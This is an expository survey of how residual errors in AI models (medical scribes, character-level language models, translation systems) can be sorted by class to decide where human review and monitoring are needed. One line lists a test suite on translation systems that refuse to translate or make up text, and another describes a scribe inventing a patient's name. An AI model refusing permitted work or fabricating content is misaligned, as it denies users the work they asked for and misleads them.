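# Classifying the errors that remain in strong AI models to decide where oversight is needed

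## Residual errors and why their kind matters for oversight

Error analysis means collecting a machine-learning model's wrong outputs and sorting them by kind. Developers have long used it to decide what to fix next. It can also help decide where people still need to check the output, and this use becomes more important as models improve. If a model gets one answer in five wrong, someone has to check everything. When only one in a hundred is wrong, checking everything takes far more work per error found, and the people responsible usually have time for only a small part of the output. Which part they should check depends on what kinds of errors remain.

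An AI medical scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then reads and signs. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports vendor-affiliated work in which 50 doctors checked 450 notes that a large language model (LLM) had written from transcripts of primary-care consultations. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, meaning something the transcript did not support. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) held clinically relevant content that the note left out. These rates are low per sentence, but an average note has 29 sentences and an average transcript has 110, so there were on average nearly four omissions per note and two hallucinated sentences in every five notes.

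The doctor could find most of these errors by going through the whole consultation again, but would then have saved no time. So it matters where the errors occur. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and 618 findings remained after a panel of other AI reviewers was told to refute any they defensibly could. At least one appeared in 31.3% of the notes. They clustered in allergy and medication details, in patients' names and sexes that nobody had stated, and in physical examinations recorded for telephone consultations.

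The total number of errors is less reliable than the pattern of errors. On a sample of the candidate errors, the reviewing model confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The pattern also depends on the method, since eleven of the twelve search passes each looked for one named kind of failure. Still, knowing to slow down at the allergy line helps a doctor more than knowing only that a third of notes have something wrong with them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 AI scribe products are in use, and that the patient body Healthwatch England has found them getting drugs and diagnoses wrong.

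### The basic terms

A residual error is one that a model still makes after more capability, data or training has removed others. Improvement tends to remove some kinds of error and leave others. *DebugBench*, a 2024 test of program repair cited in *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), found that letting a model run its code helped with syntax and reference errors but not with logic errors. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes something similar. Its researchers wrapped a small model in helper programs and kept the eight best set-ups. Accuracy was then at least 95% on every part of one test task, and the remaining errors were in three harder areas, including questions about what goal a person is pursuing.

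An error class is a named group of errors that share a cause, a form or a kind of input. A taxonomy is a set of such classes with rules for assigning errors to them. Severity is how much harm an error does, and many schemes grade it as minor, major or critical. The doctors in Asgari's study used two grades and called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

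Oversight takes three forms here. In review, a person checks an output before anyone uses it, as the signing doctor does. In monitoring, something (usually a program) watches outputs or actions and passes flagged cases to a person. Monitors can flag more cases than people can read. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), automatic monitors raised 10,453 findings over 220 runs of an AI system, and sorting by scope and severity reduced these to a readable 243. In abstention, the model declines to answer or hands the case over, and it can do this for a single field. A scribe that wrote "name inaudible" would be abstaining on the name, but the products that Fox and colleagues tested often made up a name, and one note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

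### Rate and share

Two easily confused figures describe how common a class of error is. The error rate is the number of errors in that class divided by the number of outputs, and the error share is the same number divided by the total number of errors. An invented example uses three classes. A local error is visible within a few neighbouring words, like a slip of grammar. A rare-word error garbles a name or term that appeared rarely in training. A long-range error is a conflict between distant parts of a text. An older and a newer model each produce 1,000 outputs, and no output contains more than one error.

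| Error class | Older model: errors | Rate | Share | Newer model: errors | Rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 80 | 8.0% | 80% | 8 | 0.8% | 32% |
| Rare-word | 10 | 1.0% | 10% | 8 | 0.8% | 32% |
| Long-range | 10 | 1.0% | 10% | 9 | 0.9% | 36% |
| All | 100 | 10.0% | 100% | 25 | 2.5% | 100% |

The rare-word share of errors rose from 10% to 32% because the local errors went away, not because the newer model got worse at rare words. Its rare-word error rate fell by two errors in a thousand, but two samples from one unchanged model would often differ by that much.

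The rate suggests that the rare-word problem is about as large as it always was. If the system produces 1,000 outputs a day, users used to see ten garbled terms a day and now see eight. A precaution that was worth taking against ten is probably still worth taking against eight, regardless of how the model's overall score has changed.

The share gives only the probability that an error, once made, belongs to a particular class. This helps in deciding what reviewers should train on and whether an existing check still suits the model. Suppose an automatic checker finds 90% of local errors and 20% of errors in the other two classes. It finds 76 of the older model's 100 errors, but only between 10 and 11 of the newer model's 25. Its overall success rate drops from 76% to 42%, even though it is as good at finding each class of error as before. Anyone who assumed the 76% still applied to the newer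 model would badly overestimate the protection.

The error rate also depends on which outputs are counted. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 outputs contain a rare word. Then the newer model's rare-word rate is 0.8% of all outputs but 16% of the outputs where such an error could occur. The 16% figure is the most useful one for a reviewer with time to read 50 outputs, because the 50 with rare words contain at least eight errors, while 50 picked at random would contain one or slightly more on average.

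### Four quantities for each class

To decide where to look, an overseer needs to know, for each class of error, how often it occurs, how much harm an error does if nobody stops it, how well a checker can catch it, and how long the checking takes. The overseer wants to maximise, roughly, the harm prevented per hour of checking, which depends on all four.

What an error costs varies a great deal between classes. In the data of Asgari and colleagues, 44% of hallucinations were major, against 16.7% of omissions. Yet there were so many more omissions that they made up 77% of all the major errors, so a doctor who worried only about invented content would be guarding against the smaller part of the danger. The contrast gets sharper with finer classes. Fox and colleagues found 53 cases where a scribe had dropped the doctor's working diagnosis and 44 where it had turned a phrase like "yesterday"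 into a calendar date. Their panel rated 52 of the dropped diagnoses highly important, and two of the dates. (A separate clinical rubric graded 12 of the dates critical, which is a warning about how firm such grades are.)

The catch rate is the fraction of errors in a class that a given checker finds, and it can be measured directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting known faults in the material at intervals and counting how many the reviewer spots. The measured rate depends on the reviewer's effort. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up a limited number of lines checked AI drafts with planted defects. It caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

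Whether a check can catch an error also depends on the kind of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates AI checks on payments under the main US food-assistance programme, where government auditors record where each error occurred in the case and what caused it. A household's wages may be wrong because a caseworker mistyped a figure from a pay slip, or because the applicant never mentioned a job. Both are wage errors and can lead to the same wrong payment. An AI that reads the case file could notice the typing error, but it would almost certainly miss the undisclosed job, which leaves no trace in the file. The simulation therefore gives the AI an 80% chance of flagging an error that is visible in the file and no chance of flagging one that isn't.

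Flagging an error correctly doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a human reviewer confirms and fixes 80% of the real errors flagged, so 64% of the visible errors get corrected if staff check every flag. These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements, but they separate steps, such as flagging an error and fixing it, that a single "detection" figure would combine. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same separation for chatbot answers in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They built a set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. A queue ordered only by how suspicious each answer looked and a queue that also weighed how fixable and how serious each type of error was both reached about 40% of the wrong answers. But the first queue included about 43 answers that a reviewer could correct from the evidence at hand, while the second included about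 102. The size of this gap depends heavily on fixability scores that the researchers assigned by error type and did not measure on people, but the scores don't affect the broader finding that two queues can catch equally many errors and differ in how much good they do.

Checking also takes time, which Chohlas-Wood estimates at five minutes to look into a specific flag and ten to search one part of a case without a flag. Whether that time is well spent depends on the harm avoided. The experiment in *Counting the Bandages* treated a lookup as three minutes lost and an escaped error as ten hours lost. Under those assumptions, checking every line is worthwhile once more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The threshold would be higher if errors did less harm or lookups took longer.

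Average accuracy pools the classes of error, counts every error as equally bad, and includes no information about checkers. The newer model in the table would be 97.5% accurate whether its 25 errors were spelling slips or wrong drug doses. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the system reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. Two of the systems were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate on their own. To bring the combined accuracy of system and clinicians up to 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues argue that what matters is whether the wrong cases can be identified and sent to a human. They did not break the errors down by class, so their result shows that accuracy is not enough,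 but not that classes would supply the missing information.

### Improving the model and placing oversight

Most error taxonomies are made to improve models, and for that purpose the right figure to start with is each category's share of the errors. Andrew Ng's lecture *Carrying out error analysis* gives the standard reasoning. A developer takes 100 images that a classifier got wrong and counts how many are dogs. If five are, solving the dog problem completely would lower a 10% error rate only to 9.5%, so other work may well be more useful. A 2015 study of language models extended this logic with oracles, rules that remove every error of one supposed cause to show how much of the total error that cause could explain.

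An overseer can't dismiss the dog errors just because they are rare. Five out of a hundred errors may include the only ones that hurt anybody, and a check that takes seconds may catch them all. A class can also make up most of the errors, and so deserve the developer's full attention, while being harmless or impossible for any reviewer to spot.

The error classes may also be the wrong ones for oversight. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, such as logical reasoning error, computation error and missing required element. These are intended mostly for developers' tasks, such as debugging a model, examining a benchmark or choosing between products. An AI judge classifies each failure by its first major error, using correct answers from other models and the reference answer if there is one. An overseer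 has neither and must decide whether to check an output before anyone knows it is wrong, so a class helps only if something visible in the input or output marks the cases where it can occur. Some categories have such a sign; for example, a program can detect that a required section is missing. Logical reasoning errors mostly lack one, because a fluent bad argument looks much like a good one until someone has worked through it.

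*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) classifies failures observed while operating a personal-assistant system built on LLMs. Wu first sorted the failures by the job or file in which they occurred, but dropped that scheme because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated places, and the locations neither predicted failures nor helped to prevent them. The new scheme has five classes, defined by how an error escaped notice. In one class, the model turns a fault into a plausible story. For example, a logging bug put an error page where news items should have been, and the model wrote the user a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had never happened. Software tests kept passing through most of the 22 incidents, and a person reading the output eventually caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, which is a direct reason for overseers to keep a person reading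 the output. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers one system and the people who ran that system classified its failures.

A taxonomy can also record which control could have caught each error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the usual labels for failed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) leave this out and name only the symptom or the step to blame. Their own scheme includes it, and an AI model applied the scheme to 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's earlier state, a common safeguard, would have been enough in 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

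## Sorting a model's errors with oracles

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, borrowed an idea from object detection to find out why language models make errors. They studied recurrent networks, which read text one character at a time and carry what they retain forward in a fixed-size set of numbers. Their main type was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which can retain information for longer than simpler recurrent networks. They trained the networks on most of Tolstoy's *War and Peace*. The networks then read an unseen part of the novel and, at each point, gave a probability to every possible next character. Karpathy and colleagues counted an error whenever the correct character got a probability below 0.5.

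This rule is harsh. If a network gives the right letter a probability of 0.45 and every other letter much less, its best guess is correct, but the rule still counts an error. Even a human reader couldn't be certain which word Tolstoy will choose next. So the best network's error rate of 42%, or about 140,000 errors on 330,000 characters, is less alarming than it sounds.

They also tested how far back an LSTM can use context, using Linux source code, where the closing brace of a block often comes tens or hundreds of characters after the opening one. They grouped the closing braces by this distance and compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts from counts of short character sequences and uses only about the last 20 characters. The LSTM was slightly better at distances up to about 20 characters. Beyond that, the opening brace was outside the 20-gram model's context, and the probability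 the model gave the closing brace stayed roughly constant. The LSTM's lead grew until the braces were about 60 characters apart and then slowly shrank. Long-range errors therefore become more common with distance and don't begin at any particular point.

### The six oracles

Karpathy and colleagues sorted the model's errors on the novel by applying six oracles in turn. Each oracle removed the errors that fitted one description, and the next was applied to the errors that remained.

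| Oracle | Errors it removes | What a large number would suggest | Share of the 140,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | Those that at least one of nine simple models, which see only the last one to nine characters, gets right | The network makes poor use of nearby text | 18% |
| Dynamic memory | Those in a word that also appears in the last 100 to 5,000 characters, except on its first letter | The network fails to reuse what it has just read | 6% |
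| Rare words | Those in words that occur at most five times in the training text | More training text would help | 9% |
| Word model | Those on the character after a space, quotation mark or line break | Choosing the next word is harder than spelling it | 37% |
| Punctuation | Those on punctuation marks | Punctuation is a difficulty of its own | Part of the last 30% |
| Boost | Those that vanish if the correct character gets a fixed amount of extra probability | Many of the leftover errors are near misses | Part of the last 30% |

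The idea for the memory oracle came from repeated errors in the network's predictions. If the network failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time the name appeared, it almost always failed again a few words later, with nearly the same pattern of errors. A human reader would expect the name to come back. The network did much better on the second "Mary" when it kept training on the test text as it read, a technique called dynamic evaluation.

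The percentages are upper estimates of the share of errors a remedy could remove. The n-gram oracle removes an error if any of its nine models predicts the character correctly, although nobody would know in advance which model to trust. The rare-word oracle removes every error inside a rare word, including those the network would also have made in a common word. An oracle therefore identifies errors that occur under a condition that may not have caused them.

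The order of the oracles also affects the results, as Karpathy and colleagues admit. Suppose a minor character's surname occurs twice in the training text and twice on one page of the test text, and the network gets its third letter wrong at the second mention on that page. The memory oracle could remove this error because the name has just appeared, and the rare-word oracle could remove it because the name is rare in the training text. The memory oracle runs first, so the error counts as a memory error.

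Suppose there are 100 such errors: 40 that only the memory oracle could remove, 30 that only the rare-word oracle could remove and 30 that either could. Running the memory oracle first gives 70 memory errors and 30 rare-word errors, while running the rare-word oracle first gives 40 and 60, so the order determines which class looks larger. Automatic taxonomies that give each failure a single label have a similar difficulty. Karpathy and colleagues tried to start with the errors that seemed easiest to remove, which is reasonable but doesn't solve the problem. Running each oracle once at the start and once at the end would give a range for each class. In their data, the 18% for n-gram errors is the top of such a range, because that oracle ran first. The 9% for rare words was measured after the first two oracles had removed their errors, so running the rare-word oracle earlier could have raised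 that figure but not lowered it.

### What the larger network fixed

Karpathy and colleagues then ran the same analysis on a network with about 50,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The best network had 26 times as many. The smaller network made 184,000 errors, 44,000 more than the best one. Of these extra errors, 36,000 were n-gram errors, and the boost oracle removed another 5,000. The remaining 3,000 were spread fairly evenly over the other classes.

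N-gram errors fell from about 61,000 to 25,000, while rare-word errors stayed at around 13,000. Two in five n-gram errors remained, so the paper goes too far in concluding that scaling up "almost entirely eliminates" them. Still, nearly all of the improvement came in that class, which Karpathy and colleagues took as some evidence that further progress might need new network designs and not just bigger versions of the old one.

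The comparison is limited to two networks and one novel. Both networks learned from the same text of about 2.6 million characters, so the larger one saw no more examples of any rare word than the smaller one did, and it's hardly surprising that the larger one wasn't much better at them. The order of the oracles also matters. If the larger network got better at finishing rare words that a nine-character model could also finish, the gain would be counted under n-gram errors.

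### What attention and more data did

The memory errors did turn out to depend heavily on architecture. Karpathy and colleagues had suggested letting the network attend to recent text while predicting. Transformers, which now underlie most language models, do this through attention, which gives the model direct access to earlier positions in the text. Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues tested a harder version of the "Mary" problem in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (2018). They put an invented name, "zjakdmu bmijwxn", into a passage and used it again 434 characters later. At the second mention, their 64-layer transformer did not predict the "z", but it ranked each remaining letter of the first name as the most likely. It did not predict the name when the earlier mention was removed, so it must have been copying.

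That is only one passage, and the transformer was far larger than the networks of 2015, but size wasn't the whole explanation. On a standard Wikipedia test, a smaller transformer from the same work scored 1.18 bits per character (lower is better), compared with 1.27 for a recurrent network of about the same size. With dynamic evaluation, the recurrent network reached 1.19.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, measured the effect on ordinary text. They compared attention models with models that mix information by other means, and looked at words or word pieces that complete a pair already seen earlier in the same text. These made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between the two kinds of model. On them, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat an attention-free model with 1.4 billion. Scale did help the attention-free models, just very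 inefficiently. One of them went from a perplexity of 5.00 to 3.83 on these items when it roughly doubled in size, while an attention model smaller than either version scored 2.16. (Perplexity is roughly the number of options a model is still choosing between.)

Attention alone isn't enough, though. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, a 2022 paper, compares two copies of a tiny one-layer attention model on the opening of *Harry Potter*. When the name "Dursley" came up again, the normally trained copy assigned 92% probability to the right ending, and the copy whose training data contained many repeats assigned it 10%.

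Recurrent layers have since come back, usually combined with attention, and the old division is still visible. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter transformer with a closely matched hybrid of attention and recurrent layers. The hybrid predicted most kinds of word better, especially nouns, verbs and other content words, but its advantage nearly vanished on repeated phrases. The pure transformer did better on an artificial version of the closing-brace test, with up to 1,024 tokens (words or word pieces) between the brackets. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models with only a fixed-size memory still struggle with exact copying and lookup.

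Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, divided the words of four English corpora into fifths by frequency and tested four families of transformers on them. Larger models outperformed smaller ones most on the rarest fifth. In one family whose training they could follow, models of all sizes learned common words before rare ones, and the larger models pulled ahead only after about 2,000 of 143,000 steps. This definition of "rare" is looser than a cutoff of five occurrences in training. Even so, rare-word errors, which had hardly changed in 2015, improved the most with size once models had hundreds of billions of training tokens.

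So the inference from 2015 was right about memory errors and mostly wrong about rare words, for which Karpathy and colleagues had themselves recommended more data. The two classes may also be less separate than the oracles made them look. When Oh and colleagues shortened the context, larger models lost more of their accuracy on rare words than smaller ones did, which suggests the larger models had been using earlier text to predict those words. Errors at the start of each word, the largest class, have been the most persistent. Al-Rfou and colleagues still found their transformer least certain there, and some of that uncertainty will remain because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way.

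### Following classes as models grow

An error class's slope is how fast its error rate changes as models get larger or train for longer. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, measured slopes for model-written text. Their scheme, Scarecrow, has eight categories for errors and two for passages that a reader would have to look up or would need expertise to follow. Crowd workers applied it to news article continuations written by GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), GPT-2 XL and the news-trained Grover (1.5 billion each), GPT-3 (175 billion) and human journalists. Ten workers marked each paragraph, because a single worker missed most of the problems.

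Larger models and models trained on news made fewer factual mistakes, violated common sense less often and wrote fewer incoherent passages. Mistakes in grammar and arithmetic and departures from the prompt stopped becoming rarer before GPT-3. GPT-2 Small contradicted itself less often than most of the larger models did. Dou and colleagues think its text was so incoherent that it seldom made a clear claim to contradict. If so, the larger models contradicted themselves more often because they made more clear claims, not because they were worse at consistency.

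Several of these trends depend on how one counts errors. The main results give the proportion of text that workers marked. When Dou and colleagues counted marked passages instead, grammar errors kept falling rather than levelling off, and GPT-3 repeated itself less often than the main figures suggested, but at greater length. Generation settings mattered as much as model size. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely next word, it did worse than GPT-2 XL, but with an added penalty for reusing words, it had about as few marked errors as the journalists.

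That tie with the journalists was misleading. One of the researchers reread 160 of the marked errors, and the team used these to estimate that 48% of the errors marked in GPT-3's text were real, compared with 9% in the journalists'. If false alarms become more common as text improves, marked errors will fall more slowly than real ones. Some of the levelling off may therefore come from annotators' false alarms, particularly for departures from the prompt, which were also the errors they marked most often in the journalists' text.

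The unevenness remains in newer models. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked eleven types of reasoning failure in three sizes of Qwen3 on the same 254 logic, arithmetic and planning problems. An AI model translated each reasoning step into a standard form, and fixed rules then checked it against what earlier steps had established. All eleven types occurred at every size. Five became less frequent per step between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but only one clearly did between 8 and 32 billion: continuing to reason from a hypothesis the model had already rejected.

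They express each slope as an elasticity, the logarithm of the ratio of error rates divided by the logarithm of the ratio of model sizes. For that one type it was −0.45 over the first increase in size, so the rate halved while the model grew nearly fivefold. The slopes for other types are much less certain. One such type is committing to an answer that contradicts the task or the model's own results. In the 8-billion-parameter model, solutions with this failure had ten times the odds of ending wrong, compared with others of the same length on the same task. The interval for the change in its rate over the first increase in size runs from a fall of nearly 60% to a rise of 5%, so it is not yet clear whether the rate is flat, although Li and colleagues describe it as unchanged by size.

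### Errors that set in early

Researchers can also follow classes through the training of one model. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small transformer on 100 million words and tested it repeatedly on 67 classes of English grammar. Each class has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the grammatical one should be more predictable to the model. The model's average preference was right both early and late in training for 34 classes, went from wrong to right for nine, was wrong in both periods for 24, and went from right to wrong for none.

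Their explanation is that the model first learns which words tend to follow which, and gets stuck where those statistics favor the wrong sentence. "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but "is about" is hundreds of times more common than "is irritating". This fits what Karpathy and colleagues observed in 2015, when their LSTM behaved early in training like a model that uses one previous character, and then like models that use two, three and four.

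The evidence is suggestive at best. Manna and colleagues judged by hand whether word-pair statistics could explain each class of error, and had not yet built a word-pair model to check. Of the 24 classes counted as wrong, they judged 14, and 12 of those were consistent with the idea. They excluded five because the test sentences were badly matched or odd, and five because the model barely preferred either version. The model was getting one of the 24 right by the end. It also did worse overall than every system they compared it with, including one that only counts five-word sequences. An error that persisted in this model may well disappear in a larger one with more training.

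### What a difference in slope predicts

If only model size changes, differences in slope predict which types of error will make up more of the remainder. At the 2015 rates, another 26-fold increase in size would have cut n-gram errors from 25,000 to about 10,000 and left about 12,000 rare-word errors, making rare words the larger class. An overseer could therefore have planned to move checking time from local slips to rare names. That forecast would have failed once training data grew along with the models, and a forecast for memory errors would have failed when attention was introduced, so slopes are worth measuring again whenever the architecture or the data changes.

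The trend for each type of error has to be measured by how its rate changes as models get larger. *SymDiag* (2026) reports that arithmetic slips and missing premises decline in larger models while structural failures in reasoning become more prominent. But its figures are shares of all errors, so they don't show whether structural failures became more frequent.

A flat slope can also mean that there is little left to fix. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tests how models handle faults planted in a chain of reasoning. Model size made almost no difference for superfluous steps, because small models already handled nearly all of them. Size mattered more for faulty unit conversions, which still caused errors in the largest models. Someone who looked only for the flattest slope would worry about superfluous steps when unit conversions were the bigger problem.

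The cases that go wrong can change even when the total number of errors stays steady. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), two small convolutional networks of the same size that started training from different random settings shared about 70% of their combined errors, but the smallest and largest networks shared only about 35%. Some of that drop must come from the larger network making fewer errors. If language models behave similarly, an overseer should draw fresh samples after an upgrade, even from a class whose error rate hasn't changed, because the old list of failures may no longer show where the new ones are.

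## How translation and speech recognition classify and weigh errors

Karpathy and colleagues could count errors with a program because each position in Tolstoy's text had exactly one correct next character. A sentence has many good translations, so translation researchers often have trained annotators decide which parts of a translation are wrong and how much each mistake matters. In speech recognition, a program can compare the output with a correct transcript, and researchers usually just count the words that differ.

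### Scoring a translation with MQM

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an expert annotator reads the translation against the source text and marks the span of each error, meaning the words that are wrong. The annotator then gives the span a category from a fixed list. The broad categories include accuracy (the translation changes, drops or adds meaning), terminology, fluency (grammar, spelling and punctuation) and style, and each has subcategories such as omission or awkward style. Last comes severity, and each grade of severity carries a weight. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, use 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, whatever the category. They add up the weights and turn the total into a score out of 100:

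score = 100 × (1 − total weight ÷ number of words), with 0 as the lowest possible score

Suppose a German medicine leaflet tells patients to take one tablet twice a day with water, never on an empty stomach, and to keep the package away from children. A system translates this into 20 English words: "Please do take one tablet twice a day together with water, and keep the package out of reach of children."

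| Span | Category | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never on an empty stomach" (missing) | Accuracy: omission | Major | 5 |
| "Please do take" | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| "together with" | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 |

The score is 100 × (1 − 7/20), or 65. Seven minor style errors in the same 20 words would also give 65, so an overseer who wants to know what to check needs the list of errors, not just the score. The score also depends heavily on the severity grade. If the annotator thought the missing warning could seriously harm a patient and graded it critical, the total weight would be 27, more than the number of words, and the score would be 0.

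Annotators agree less about severity than about category. Magdy and colleagues had two annotators label the same 377 items. Where both had marked overlapping words, Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect) was 0.68 for the broad category and 0.43 for severity. Every category carries the same weight, so the score depends only on which errors the annotators mark and on their severity labels, the less reliable of the two. The annotators usually marked errors in the same places (0.82 out of 1 for overlap) but often disagreed about where an error began and ended (0.44 for identical spans).

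### What ESA gives up

Error Span Annotation (ESA) saves time by not requiring a category for every error. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) explains that annotators mark each error span as minor or major and then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. For the leaflet, they would record one major error, two minor ones and a score of perhaps 50. That is enough to rank translation systems, but nobody could tell from the labels that the major error was an omission rather than, say, a wrong drug name. Someone could go back to the marked spans and add categories later.

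Zouhar and colleagues also tested a contrastive version, in which annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. Professional translators judged Japanese translations of English texts by nine machine systems and one human. When they saw three translations at once instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. They also marked fewer errors per passage, 1.5 instead of 1.9. The translations were the same, so the number of errors marked depends partly on how people look for them. Nobody can tell from these counts alone whether the annotators missed more errors or raised fewer false alarms.

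### What strong translation systems still get wrong

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year, and its older test texts are now too easy for the best ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

For the 2025 round, the organisers picked harder texts. A model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone scored every paragraph. The organisers averaged these scores for each document, kept the documents that looked hardest and removed garbled ones by hand. They discarded 90% of the speech clips at the first step and about two thirds of the rest by hand. Similar predictions can help decide which outputs to send to a reviewer. The comparison covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and professional annotators judged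 about half of the pairs. They used MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, and ESA for the other pairs they judged.

Speech was the hardest kind of text to translate and literature the easiest. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that speech was hard because the systems worked from automatic transcripts, so some of the errors probably came from speech recognition. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the organisers selected for difficulty only in news, speech and social media. They had too little material to do so in the other domains, and the English literary text was two chapters of one amateur story. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge rated speech and literature equally difficult in the 2024 test set, at 8.3 points out of 100. In the 2025 set, speech rose to 17.3 and literature only to 9.9, although the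 passages in both had become longer. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that fiction needs less checking than speech.

Human judges also corrected the automatic rankings. The Shy-hunyuan-MT system came first on automatic scores for every language pair except one, but people rated it considerably lower than the top systems. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs.

Most of the WMT25 annotators recorded no error categories, so its evidence on kinds of error comes mainly from test suites, which are sets of texts that researchers build around one suspected weakness. Six suites found that leading systems still had trouble with non-standard input, complex language and specialist terms, and in some language pairs with choosing the right gender or making words agree in gender. A test suite can measure how often a system fails on a particular difficulty, but not how often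 that difficulty comes up in ordinary text, and it covers only weaknesses that somebody thought to look for.

The 2026 round relied even more on people and on ESA. WMT (2026) planned for human annotators to judge essentially all submitted systems, using contrastive evaluation. It also widened the definition of a translation error to include ignoring instructions that came with the text, such as a glossary to follow or a level of formality. Annotators were to use a protocol based on ESA, so the errors they marked would probably again have no category. Test suites again provide some of the missing detail about error types. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists eight, including suites on legal terms in different varieties of German, systems that assume a person is male when translating from Turkish, and systems that refuse to translate or make up text.

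### Searching for hard examples

Xu and colleagues used a program to search the web for texts that systems translate badly. An AI model drew up about 3,000 topics. In each trial, a model found a short text on one topic, three systems translated it into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian, and an AI judge scored the results. The program kept trying new topics but returned to those with the worst scores so far. The hardest topics it found included the difference between a prison and a jail, leasehold estates and victim impact statements. Texts on these topics are full of legal distinctions that other languages may not make. German, for example, ordinarily uses the same word, *Gefängnis*, for a prison and a jail.

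An AI model then marked the errors in 250 of the hard examples, using MQM categories. Terminology (47.7%) and accuracy (42.3%) made up 90% of the errors. Xu and colleagues argue that this distribution is "a faithful reflection" of where the best systems fail, because modern translation systems have largely solved fluency. The model graded 70.7% of all errors as major and 8.0% as critical.

That goes further than their evidence. The figures are shares of the errors in texts that the program chose because their translations scored badly, and Xu and colleagues note that a judge focused on fluency would have led the search to more fluency errors. The choice of judge matters. When a different automatic scorer alone guided the search, the texts it found became harder by that scorer's ratings but slightly easier by the first judge's. The first judge worked better as the guide, since the texts found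 with it also became harder by the second scorer's ratings.

The same problem affects a comparison between two of the systems. Accuracy errors made up 53.7% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but 37.6% of those by its smaller Gemma 3, which had a larger share of fluency errors. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that Gemini gives up accuracy for fluency. But these are shares of each system's own errors, so they don't show that Gemini makes accuracy errors more often than Gemma.

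It also matters whether a person or a model assigns the categories. Magdy and colleagues had people apply MQM to 6,113 errors in translations between English and Arabic dialects, with very different results:

| Broad category | Xu and colleagues: hard web texts, labelled by an AI model | Magdy and colleagues: Arabic dialects, labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.3% | 77.5% |
| Terminology | 47.7% | 3.9% |
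| Fluency | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Style | 5.1% | 10.8% |
| Other | none reported | 0.2% |

Some of the difference must come from the texts, since legal writing has more technical terms than television dialogue, but some may come from the labelling. Nearly all the errors that Xu's model classified as terminology were words "inappropriate for context", and a human annotator might well have labelled many of those as mistranslations, which count as accuracy errors. The combined share of terminology and accuracy errors differs much less between the two sets, at 90% and 81%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most of the errors in both sets were about meaning rather than grammar or style, but not that terminology is the main remaining problem.

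### When the categories miss what matters

Magdy and colleagues collected their data to support an objection to MQM. Six large language models translated television dialogue in seven Arabic dialects into English, and also translated English into five of the dialects. Two senior linguists and four trained assistants classified the errors, putting 60% of them in a single subcategory, mistranslation. The researchers reported that this subcategory had become a catch-all for problems that had little in common. It could include output that missed the speaker's intent, used the wrong form of address, translated a proverb word for word, or was in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, when the task called for Moroccan.

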